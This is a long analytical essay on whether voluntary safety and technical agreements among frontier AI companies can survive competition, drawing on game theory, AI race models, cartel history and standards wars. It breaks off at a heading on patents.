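# Can private agreements among AI companies survive competition between them?

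## What AI companies agree on with each other, and what it would mean for an agreement to survive

AI companies compete for the same customers, staff and capital, but they also make agreements with each other. Some are technical, such as a common format that lets one company's software work with another's. Others concern safety, such as agreements to exchange warnings about threats, to test products before release, or to let outsiders check the results. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, went further and called for developers to improve their systems more slowly, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

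The agreements matter most among frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, usually taken to include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. (A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT.) No regulator enforces most of their agreements, and companies that joined voluntarily can leave. It is an open question whether these agreements can survive competition, and the answer probably depends on the kind of agreement.

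### What counts as a private framework

A private framework is a standing arrangement among several companies, which write its rules or procedures themselves and have no legal duty to join. Treaties fall outside this definition because states make them and are bound by them. Statutes do too, because they apply to every company within their scope, including those that objected. A contract between two companies is private and voluntary, but it binds only those two, and a court can enforce it. Anthropic has many such contracts with its rivals, including Google, which is also its shareholder, supplier and reseller, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A company's own safety policy covers only that company, and its managers can rewrite it without consulting anyone else.

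Some arrangements resemble private frameworks but fall just short. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III presented ten principles for AI, which Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to develop. *King Charles unveiling 'human-centered' AI principles with tech giants* (2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, which helped to run the discussions, said the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. One principle holds that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and it is hard to imagine what would prove that a company had broken it.

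ServiceNow, a business software company, has an alliance with eleven founding members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Partners' pre-integrated products must pass ServiceNow's own certification, according to The Paypers' *ServiceNow launches AI governance alliance with Stripe*. That is a real condition, but the arrangement resembles a supplier programme, in which firms accept one company's terms to reach its customers.

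### What a member gives up

Agreements among AI companies differ enormously in what they cost a member, and it helps to put them in order.

The least demanding kind of agreement is a common technical format, or compatibility standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to look after shared formats for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It had more than 300 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). In November 2026 Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google, Meta, Cloudflare, Modal and RadixArk became founding members of a consortium around SGLang, a free program for running trained models, according to NewsBreak's *LMSYS Org Forms SGLang Consortium with NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Meta* (2026). Members of such groups spend engineering time and get products that work together.

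Sharing information is somewhat riskier, because a company may reveal a weakness to a rival or give away a discovery that was expensive to make. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 partly so that companies could discuss safety with each other. Companies also share information without any framework. In December 2026, AI companies told the US National Security Agency about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption in current use. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other technology companies then jointly backed the government's advice to move to newer methods. But the companies disclosed these discoveries to a government agency, which is easier than telling a competitor.

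The next type of agreement is the safety standard, a rule that requires members to test, protect or withhold a product to reduce harm. Compliance takes money and time, and customers may notice no difference in the product. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to write standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which cites a press report based on unnamed sources.

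A company that accepts inspection also gives up control over what outsiders learn. An inspector may find a fault that embarrasses the company or delays a launch. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside six governments in November 2026. In doing so, they agreed to permit some independent testing of their models (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). In the United States, OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models for a voluntary government review by June 2026, when the White House publicly pressed Meta to do the same (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Each company arranges that review with the government rather than through a private agreement with other companies.

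Companies give up the most under restraint agreements, which commit members to develop or release less, or later, than each would alone. A member may lose sales and its place among the leaders. Amodei's call for pacing falls in this class. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI, without halting it completely, so that safety work can keep up. So far, most restraint agreements are only proposals.

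The order holds only for typical cases. A shared format can be a heavy burden for a company whose own format wasn't chosen, and an inspection is a light one if the inspector sees little. One document can also mix several kinds of promise. The companies behind the Paris call, for example, agreed to common technical standards, disclosure of risks, independent testing and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. Signatories could keep the easy promises promptly and neglect the hard ones for years, so it makes sense to judge each promise separately.

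### Agreements that governments convened

Several of the best-known agreements are only partly private. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to test models before release, among other things. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments gathered similar commitments from sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul, including a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the model's risks below a set threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls and outside audits and, like the other two agreements, has no legal force.

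It can be unclear whose agreement such a document is. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly pitched the Accord at a state dinner and then drafted it himself, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). The government has since become involved in the timetable. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January (CNA, 2026).

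By contrast, the companies behind SAFA first wanted a body under federal oversight, but the White House told them to find agreement within the industry before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026). They then went ahead without the government.

Companies may keep a promise made at the White House because they fear a law or a public rebuke from the president. If so, the promise could lapse when the political mood changes, and its survival until then is weak evidence of what the companies would do on their own.

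### Free riding and defection

Suppose eight restaurants on one street, after a food-poisoning scare, agree to close every Monday for a deep clean and to put a sign about it in the window. Diners come back to the street. A ninth restaurant, which never joined the agreement, stays open on Mondays, skips the deep clean, and fills its tables with the returning diners. The ninth restaurant is free riding, because it benefits from the others' restraint and reputation without bearing the cost.

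Suppose one of the eight restaurants keeps the sign in its window but spends Monday doing the accounts. It is secretly defecting, which means breaking the agreed rule while others keep it. Another might defect openly by taking down the sign and serving Monday lunch. Every restaurant on the street can see that Monday lunch would be profitable, and it becomes more profitable the more faithfully the others stay closed.

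AI companies face the same temptation with far more money at stake. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that its run-rate revenue, which projects the recent pace of sales over a full year, rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to about $81 billion a month later. OpenAI's revenue on a similar measure was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected earlier reports that had put OpenAI about $20 billion higher. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently,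 so the gap between them is inexact. Anthropic also had higher revenue in the third quarter, at about $17 billion compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

A single release can move an AI company's sales. OpenAI's surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. Hindustan Times reports that its next model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received, and that by the end of November annualized revenue was roughly where it had been two months earlier, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old.

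That last figure gives a rough upper limit on how much revenue a company would lose by waiting. If it released nothing for six months, all its products would be at least six months old, and products of that age brought in less than a fifth of Anthropic's recent revenue. The real loss would be smaller, because many customers would keep paying for an older model if there were no newer one. It would be smaller still if rivals waited too, which is the whole commercial case for an agreement.

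Rivals outside the agreement might keep developing their models during a pause. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and change them. These models lag behind closed ones by only about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Hürriyet Daily News cites. They are also cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's flagship. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. On these numbers, if a group of closed developers paused for much longer than four months, free models would risk catching up with theirs.

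The four-month lag may not be constant, however. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. If followers catch up partly by copying the leaders, they would also slow down, at least a little, if the leaders did. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much of the catching up comes from copying.

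Fixed bills add to the pressure. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and about half falls due by the end of 2030. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Much of this money is owed whether or not a new model comes out on time. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make it improve its models more slowly than rivals that accept no such limits, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

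Anthropic released two new model variants on 9 November, about two months after Amodei's call and one day before it set a price range for its shares. Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown, so I wouldn't call the release hypocritical.

### Four tests of survival

People who claim that an agreement "survived" can mean quite different things. Four tests separate them:

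1. The body still exists.
2. The leading firms remain in it.
3. Members follow its rules.
4. Its rules are no weaker than at the start.

An organisation can easily pass the test of existence while failing the others. After ten years, the restaurants' association may still have a chairman, a website and a sign in every member's window. But the two busiest restaurants may have left, half of the remaining kitchens may skip the clean, and the members may have voted to change "every Monday" to "regularly". Nobody has much reason to close the association, because the dues are small compared with the cost of cleaning and the local news would report the closure.

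Membership figures can mislead, because an agreement can have many members and still lack the important ones. The companies and institutions that joined the Agentic AI Foundation in October include the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation. Such broad membership helps a technical format, which becomes more useful with every user. A safety agreement depends much more on the few developers at the frontier, and the Paris call included ten companies but neither Google nor Meta. The leading firms also change, so an agreement could stop covering the frontier without losing any members if a newcomer overtook them.

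Compliance needs to be assessed together with the strength of the rules, because members who write their own rules can reach perfect compliance by weakening them. Even combined, the four tests measure only durability. An agreement that required almost nothing from the start can pass all of them forever, so how much an agreement requires of its members matters as much as how long it lasts.

The evidence for each test also varies in quality. Anyone can check from public announcements whether a body exists and who belongs to it, and can compare old rules with new ones if the body publishes both. Checking whether members follow the rules usually requires looking inside the companies. The AI agreements are also too new to show slow failures. The Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023, the Agentic AI Foundation from the end of 2025 and the White House Accord from September 2026. Chemical makers,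 nuclear operators and stockbrokers have run private schemes for decades, and their records include such failures.

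## When breaking an agreement pays: the incentives worked through

Suppose two AI developers agree to test every new model for three months before releasing it. Both would be better off if they both kept this rule than if they both dropped it, because customers trust tested products more and neither developer falls behind. But each would earn the most by releasing early while its rival was still testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who both confess even though they would get short sentences if both stayed silent.

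Some invented numbers help. The table gives one developer's profit in a single period.

| | Its rival keeps the rule | Its rival breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the rule | 6 | 1 |
| It breaks the rule | 10 | 3 |

If the rival keeps the rule, breaking it earns 10 instead of 6. If the rival breaks it, breaking it too earns 3 instead of 1. So a developer that looks only at this period will break the rule whatever it expects its rival to do. If both developers reason this way, each earns 3, when each could have earned 6 by keeping the rule. Economists write T (temptation) for the 10, R (reward) for the 6 and P (punishment) for the 3. A court could remove the incentive to break the rule by fining violators more than 4, but private frameworks usually have no court to enforce them.

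### When the same companies meet again

Developers release models repeatedly, so one that breaks the agreement now can lose the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose both keep the rule until one breaks it, and neither keeps it after that. The developer that breaks it earns 10 once and 3 in every later period, instead of 6 in every period.

Whether the cheat comes out ahead depends on how much it cares about later profits. The discount factor, written δ, is what a dollar of profit one period from now is worth to the company today. At δ = 0.9 it is worth 90 cents. Keeping the rule for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

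δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the numbers above, this is 4/7, or about 0.57. Most companies meet that easily, since they value next quarter's dollar at well over 57 cents.

The size of P matters a lot. If each developer earned 5 instead of 3 after the agreement collapsed, δ would have to reach 0.8, because the collapse would hurt less and so do less to deter cheating. The 1 that a loyal developer earns while its rival cheats isn't in the formula. It doesn't affect the rival's decision to cheat, though it may well discourage companies from joining the agreement.

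Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, studied how firms keep prices high together without an explicit agreement. They argue that retaliation works only if the cheat loses enough from it and the other firms find it in their own interest to carry it out. In the testing example, the other developer would retaliate readily, since it earns more by releasing early once its rival has done so. But retaliating means skipping safety tests, so carrying out the threat that holds the agreement together would cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent.

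Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two very patient firms can still compete in every period because each expects the other to, and theory doesn't show which pattern a given industry will settle into.

### Slow detection, and a race that might end

Rivals may take a while to notice a breach. If they need k periods to find out and respond, the cheat collects 10 in each of those periods before its profit drops to 3, and the condition becomes

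δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

When k = 1, this is the same formula as before. δ must exceed about 0.76 when k = 2 and about 0.87 when k = 4. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same pattern for firms that can change their prices only every few periods. Outside inspection can help by shortening the lag.

The race may also end for good, for example if one developer makes a breakthrough that no rival can match, and then nobody would be left to punish an old breach. If this happens with probability h in each period, and profits afterward don't depend on who kept the rule, a developer weighs the next period by δ(1 − h) instead of δ. With δ = 0.95 and h = 0.2, that weight is 0.76, so the agreement barely holds when detection takes two periods and fails when it takes four.

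| Periods before rivals respond | Discount factor needed | Highest h the agreement can bear, if δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | about 40% |
| 2 | 0.76 | about 20% |
| 3 | 0.83 | about 13% |
| 4 | 0.87 | about 8% |

How worrying these figures are depends on the length of a period, which the algebra does not specify. If a period is a year, a developer that sees a 20% chance each year of the race ending can be trusted with a generous detection lag of two years. At 50%, the tolerable lag falls to about nine months. The same agreement with the same inspectors could therefore hold among companies that expect decades of competition and fail among companies that expect the race to end soon. Some developers have at least planned for the race to end. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company expresses concern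 that late-stage development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

Ivaldi and colleagues reach the same adjustment, δ(1 − h), for two firms when either may invent something that drives the other out of the market. They assume that cheating doesn't affect who makes the invention, but in AI it might, because a developer that skips tests or keeps training during a pause could get to the breakthrough sooner. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and that each period of cheating adds four percentage points to the cheat's chance of winning. The temptation rises from 10 to 14, and the discount factor needed at k = 2 rises from 0.76 to 0.85, so an agreement that barely held before would now fail.

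It may also be hard to tell a breach from good luck. If a rival's new model is surprisingly strong, the rival may have ignored the agreement, or its researchers may have had a good idea. Sellers have a similar problem when their sales collapse and they can't see whether a competitor cut its price or customers stopped buying. In the version Ivaldi and colleagues analyze, firms respond with price wars that last just long enough to deter cheating, then cooperate again. That is less wasteful than ending the agreement over every suspicion. But if customers stop buying in more than half of all periods, even the threat of an endless price war won't deter cheating.

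They consider collusion on research and development "very unlikely" because outsiders can't easily see what a research department is doing, and the results are uncertain and slow to arrive. This is a bigger problem for promises to cut back on training or research than for promises to test before release, since everybody can see a release.

The formulas also assume two identical companies, an all-or-nothing choice, the same profits in every period, certain detection after the lag and permanent punishment. The assumption of steady profits fits AI especially poorly. Growth makes future profits worth more, so a growth rate of g per period multiplies the discount factor by 1 + g. At 10% growth, the 0.76 above becomes 0.84, which is enough for a lag of three periods but still not for four. But growth also attracts new competitors, who reduce the profits that cooperation protects.

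### More members, and impatient ones

For price cartels there is a simple result on numbers. If n equal firms share a monopoly profit, each gets 1/n of it for as long as the cartel lasts. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole profit once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement pays only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.67 for three. It would be 0.83 for the six companies that signed the White House Accord and 0.94 for the sixteen that made commitments in Seoul. These figures exaggerate the difficulty for AI companies, since none would win every customer by skipping a safety test. But they face the same basic problem, because the more companies share the benefit of an agreement, the less each one loses when it collapses.

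The members also differ in patience. Ivaldi and colleagues consider three firms, two of them patient and one a "maverick" that cares more about immediate profit. The patient firms can keep the maverick in by giving it a larger share of the market. If their discount factor is 0.8, each needs at least 20% of the market to keep to the agreement, which leaves up to 60% for the maverick. Even this fails if the maverick's discount factor is below 0.4. An AI company that urgently needed revenue to pay for computing might behave like the maverick, but a safety rule doesn't divide up the market, so the other members would have to offer that company some other benefit to keep it in.

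A company with a clearly better product is also hard to hold to an agreement. It gains more from each customer it takes, and it has less to fear from a fight with weaker rivals. Shared ownership makes breaking an agreement less tempting, because a firm gains less by taking business from a company it partly owns. Google is a shareholder in Anthropic, so it may be slightly less tempted.

### Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma at all

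The argument so far depends on T being larger than R, so that a developer earns most by cheating while its rival keeps the rule. Suppose instead that customers leave a company that is alone in skipping safety tests. Its profit from cheating falls from 10 to 5, below the 6 it would earn by keeping the rule. If both companies skip the tests, customers have nowhere safer to go, so both still earn 3.

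Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag but will settle for a hare if he thinks the others are about to leave. With these numbers, a developer should keep the rule if it thinks the probability that its rival will keep it is at least two-thirds. (If p is that probability, keeping the rule earns 6p + 1(1 − p) on average and breaking it earns 5p + 3(1 − p).) The agreement can hold without punishment if each company has good reason to believe the other will keep the rule, and an inspector's report could be enough.

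Fear of a disaster can have a similar effect, provided that one reckless developer creates most of the danger and a second adds little to it. Two companies in the same market could therefore be in different games, because one believes in the danger and the other doesn't. Public statements won't show which company is in which game, because in both games every company wants its rivals to show restraint. A chief executive who calls on the whole industry to slow down might be willing to do so once reassured that rivals will too, or might still prefer to cheat.

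Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), treat the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which, in the wording Felstead quotes, everyone would be better off cooperating, yet each believes that defecting is in its own interest. They identify five factors that closely match the parts of the game. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts others to do so, gains more from mutual cooperation (a higher R), loses less by being the only one to cooperate, gains less by exploiting a cooperative rival (a lower T), and fares worse under mutual defection (a lower P). Several of these factors depend on what companies believe, so better evidence about a danger could change the incentives without any new rule.

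*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, is much more pessimistic. Dasdan argues that AI developers do better by defecting, whatever others do, and that repeated interaction can't sustain cooperation because that would require patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions. These conditions are stricter than necessary. The firms in the price-war model above cooperate even though they can't observe each other perfectly, and a game that may end in any period can sustain cooperation if the chance of ending is small enough. Dasdan also cites Russia and Ukraine's escalating drone production as evidence, but two armies at war have far less reason to cooperate than two companies that may share investors and suppliers.

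He does cite a more hopeful precedent. Elinor Ostrom found that communities could manage shared resources such as fisheries when the group was small, its boundaries were clear, members could monitor each other and penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence. Frontier developers are a small group, but they are much less able than those communities to monitor and penalise each other.

Whether breaking an agreement pays probably depends on what was promised. A promise to test models before release could be a stag hunt if business customers insist on testing, since each company would then do best by keeping the promise as long as the others did. A promise to hold back a much stronger model looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by breaking the promise whatever the others do, because buyers have moved quickly to whichever model is best.

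### A race with one winner

In a repeated game, companies can punish each other in later rounds for breaking an agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that is won only once, so there is no later round in which to punish anyone.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by taking risks when μ is low. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as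 much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. It also takes on an extra risk of ε in the one race out of n that it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams, n, or the enmity between them, e, rises.

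Armstrong and colleagues then let each team know its own capability, and finally let every team know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

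Information usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and when every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. But if both skill and enmity matter little, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

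The information in this model is about capability, so the result is not an argument against inspecting whether companies keep the rules. The teams never learn how careful their rivals are being, and they can't make a deal that depends on it. In the repeated game, learning about a breach sooner makes cooperation easier. Together, the two models suggest that inspectors should report whether a company kept the rules and reveal as little as possible about how good its next model is. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capability can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

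The model's most doubtful assumption is that there will be a single winner. The AI market has had several leaders at once, and none has kept the best model for long. If that continues, the repeated game is the better guide. The race model becomes more relevant if developers come to believe that one breakthrough will decide the winner. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the race model, and the paper suggests joint projects and mergers as ways to lower it. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with the right values comes close to human-level general AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. That pledge would take enmity towards such rivals close to zero, but only if OpenAI would accept that a rival met the description.

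### What happened to price cartels

Price cartels offer a way to test the theory because economists have studied them for decades. George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels were fundamentally unstable because members would secretly cut prices. Levenstein and Suslow's review of the evidence, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), found a much more mixed record. Average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the large samples, and the typical cartel lasted five or six years. Many collapsed within a year, while others lasted decades. One attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide lasted only from January to November 1990 because a major producer refused to cooperate. De Beers' diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

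In case studies of nineteen industries, cheating ended three of fifty cartels, fewer than Stigler's argument would suggest. New competitors broke up just over a third, bargaining problems about a quarter, and wars and legal action together roughly another quarter.

Larger samples of international cartels seem to contradict this, since they attribute between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to cheating and disagreement, but they put secret price-cutting and open quarrels over market shares in one category. The case studies are biased toward successful cartels, which researchers like to write about and which leave better records. Cheating probably caused more than three in fifty breakdowns, but fewer than Stigler expected.

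Members were still tempted to cheat, and successful cartels worked hard to control this, which in the repeated game means keeping k small. Some sold everything through a joint agency, so that no member could set its own price. Several European cartels sent their sales figures to a Swiss company called Fides, which returned the totals. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a member that sold more than its quota had to buy the next year from a member that had sold less than its own.

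The cartels seldom punished cheating in the way the basic theory assumes. American sugar refiners met weekly to settle what their agreement left unclear, and outside the South they either ignored breaches or matched them without abandoning the agreement. Bromine producers negotiated compensation. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since troubled cartels have more to retaliate against, but the findings suggest that an AI agreement would be better off with a procedure for disputes and revisions than with a threat of harsh retaliation. AI companies would probably need to revise their agreement more often than these cartels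 did, because a rule about testing can become outdated within a year.

The data only partly support the formulas. The 2011 study found that changes in firms' own discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, which supports the emphasis on patience, although market interest rates had no such effect. The effect of the number of firms is less clear. In one set of American cases, 52% of cartels with ten or fewer firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones, the reverse of what 1 − 1/n implies. Large cartels usually had a trade association to organise them, which may explain the difference. A study of Japanese export cartels found that they had shorter lives where demand grew faster, although the theory predicts that growth should help. British evidence suggests that moderate growth is best for collusion, perhaps because very fast growth brings uncertainty and new competitors.

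Experience helped too. Swedish brewers spent a decade in largely unsuccessful negotiations before they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894, and their next one, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. If an early agreement among AI companies failed, later attempts might still succeed.

All these durations may be misleading. Prosecutors in effect chose several of the samples, and *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most published estimates put the share of cartels that authorities uncover at only 10% to 33%. Nobody knows whether the hidden ones last longer. Some cartels also existed for years on paper with little effect on prices.

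### Secret cartels and open safety rules

A price cartel is an imperfect comparison for a safety agreement. Where cartels are illegal, members have to hide their meetings and records, which makes it harder to check on each other. AI companies can publish a safety rule, hire auditors and publicly accuse a company of breaking it. Customers may try to break a cartel because it harms them, but they may benefit from a safety rule, and some will insist on it.

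Other differences make a cartel easier to sustain than a safety agreement. Cartel members earn higher profits by keeping their agreement. A safety rule costs its members money now in return for a lower risk of accidents and perhaps a better reputation, and much of that benefit goes to the public. This puts R closer to P in the game, so cooperation requires a higher discount factor. Prices are also easier to measure than precautions. A refiner that cuts its price must tell its customers, whereas a developer can cut short a safety test without telling anyone outside the company. Many of the cartels that lasted also sold products such as cement, diamonds and beer, which change far more slowly than AI models.

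Legal cartels make a fairer comparison. Before the Second World War, companies in many countries could form international cartels openly. They could talk freely, collect information and impose penalties, but they generally couldn't ask a court to enforce the agreement. AI companies with a voluntary safety rule are in roughly the same position. The samples that Levenstein and Suslow compiled don't show that openness made cartels last much longer. International cartels, most of them from the period when such agreements were widely legal, lasted 3.7 to 7.3 years on average, depending on the sample, and prosecuted cartels lasted 5 to 7.5 years.

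Researchers dated the cartels' endings differently, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable, and the outbreak of the Second World War cut some of the legal cartels short. Legal Japanese export cartels, which had the active support of the state, lasted longest, at ten years on average.

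## Technical standards and threat information: cooperation that pays each member

Cartels needed quotas and shared sales figures because a member could earn more by breaking the agreement. Shared technical formats, or compatibility standards, mostly avoid this problem. If a garden hose maker switched to its own connector, nobody would enforce the standard, but the hose wouldn't fit its customers' taps, so customers would buy a different one.

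AI products work the same way. Suppose customers want to use five AI models with 1,000 outside tools, such as calendars and databases. Without a shared format, each pair of model and tool needs its own connection, for a total of 5,000. A shared format reduces that to 1,005 adapters, one for each model and each tool. A developer that abandons the format has to build 1,000 connections itself, or persuade 1,000 tool makers to do it, while its rivals' products keep working.

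In the game from the previous section, a developer earned 6 if both it and its rival kept the agreement and 10 if it alone broke it. Once a format is widely used, a developer that abandons it alone might earn only 2. Developers then stay even if they care only about this quarter's profit, and nobody has to detect or punish violations. But as in the stag hunt, each company has to expect the others to take part, because a format that nobody else uses is worthless. Most of the difficulty therefore comes before the standard is widely used.

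### From one company's format to common property

Many standards start as one company's solution to its own problem. The company publishes a specification, which sets out what messages two products must exchange, and gives away working code so that others can try it easily. Makers of add-on products usually come first, since they want to reach that company's customers. Once enough of them have adopted the specification, a rival's customers ask why its product can't use the add-ons, and the rival has to choose between adopting a competitor's format and launching its own.

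Adopting a competitor's format is risky while the competitor still owns it. The owner could start charging for it, or could change it a week before launching a product already built for the new version. Owners of successful formats therefore often hand them to a neutral body, where several companies share control and changes go through a public procedure. The original owner loses some control over the format, but more companies use it, which makes the owner's other products more useful.

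### Format wars

Two companies may both want a common format and still fail to get one, because each prefers its own. Suppose a company earns 7 if both use its format, 5 if both use its rival's, and 2 if they use different ones. If it expects the rival to give in with probability p, insisting on its own format earns 7p + 2(1 − p) on average, and adopting the rival's earns 2p + 5(1 − p). Insisting earns more whenever p is above 3/8. So if each company thinks there is an even chance that the other will give in, both insist, and both earn 2.

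Something like this happened with the successor to the DVD, when Sony and its allies backed a high-definition disc called Blu-ray and Toshiba backed HD DVD. The DVD Forum, an industry body that included both companies, had endorsed HD DVD, but Sony's group carried on with Blu-ray. Talks on a single format failed in 2005, and both discs went on sale in 2006. Film studios split between them, and many customers waited to see which would win.

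Each side then spent money to help its format win. Sony put a Blu-ray drive in every PlayStation 3. In August 2007 Paramount and DreamWorks Animation committed to HD DVD in return for incentives that press reports put at $150 million. In January 2008 Warner Bros. chose Blu-ray, large retailers followed, and Toshiba gave up within seven weeks. The next year Toshiba announced its own Blu-ray player. Nobody had to force it to adopt Blu-ray once the winner was clear, but the DVD Forum had no way to make its members agree on a format beforehand. As a result, studios stopped releasing films for the HD DVD players that people had already bought.

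### Private extensions and the web

A company can also follow the standard but add features that work only in its own product. Customers who rely on those features find it hard to leave. Web browser makers have done this extensively.

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 1994 to look after the web's common formats, including HTML, the language of web pages. Browser makers joined voluntarily. W3C published recommendations and had no inspectors or fines to enforce them. Netscape and Microsoft, both members, competed by adding their own features to HTML. For example, Netscape's browser could make text blink, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer could make it scroll across the screen. Internet Explorer also ran a type of small program that other browsers couldn't, so some sites worked properly only in Internet Explorer.

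By 2003 more than 90% of web use went through Internet Explorer. Many designers tested their pages in that browser and ignored the written standard. Departing from the standard now did Microsoft little harm, while rival browsers that followed it seemed broken. When a company leaves a standard, the side that ends up with fewer compatible partners suffers, and a dominant company can bring its partners along when it leaves.

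Competition eventually reversed this. Firefox, released in 2004, took users from Microsoft, and in 2005 volunteers published a test page called Acid2, which showed a smiling face only if a browser followed the standards. Anyone could run the test in a few seconds and post a picture if the face came out mangled. The version of Internet Explorer released in 2009 passed the test.

W3C did less well than its standards, losing control of the best known, HTML. In 2004 Apple, Mozilla and Opera thought W3C was taking HTML in the wrong direction and set up their own group. In 2019 W3C agreed that this group's version would be the only one. W3C still has the leading firms as members. The change hardly mattered to web users, who needed a common language and didn't care who maintained it.

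### Patents that become valuable too late

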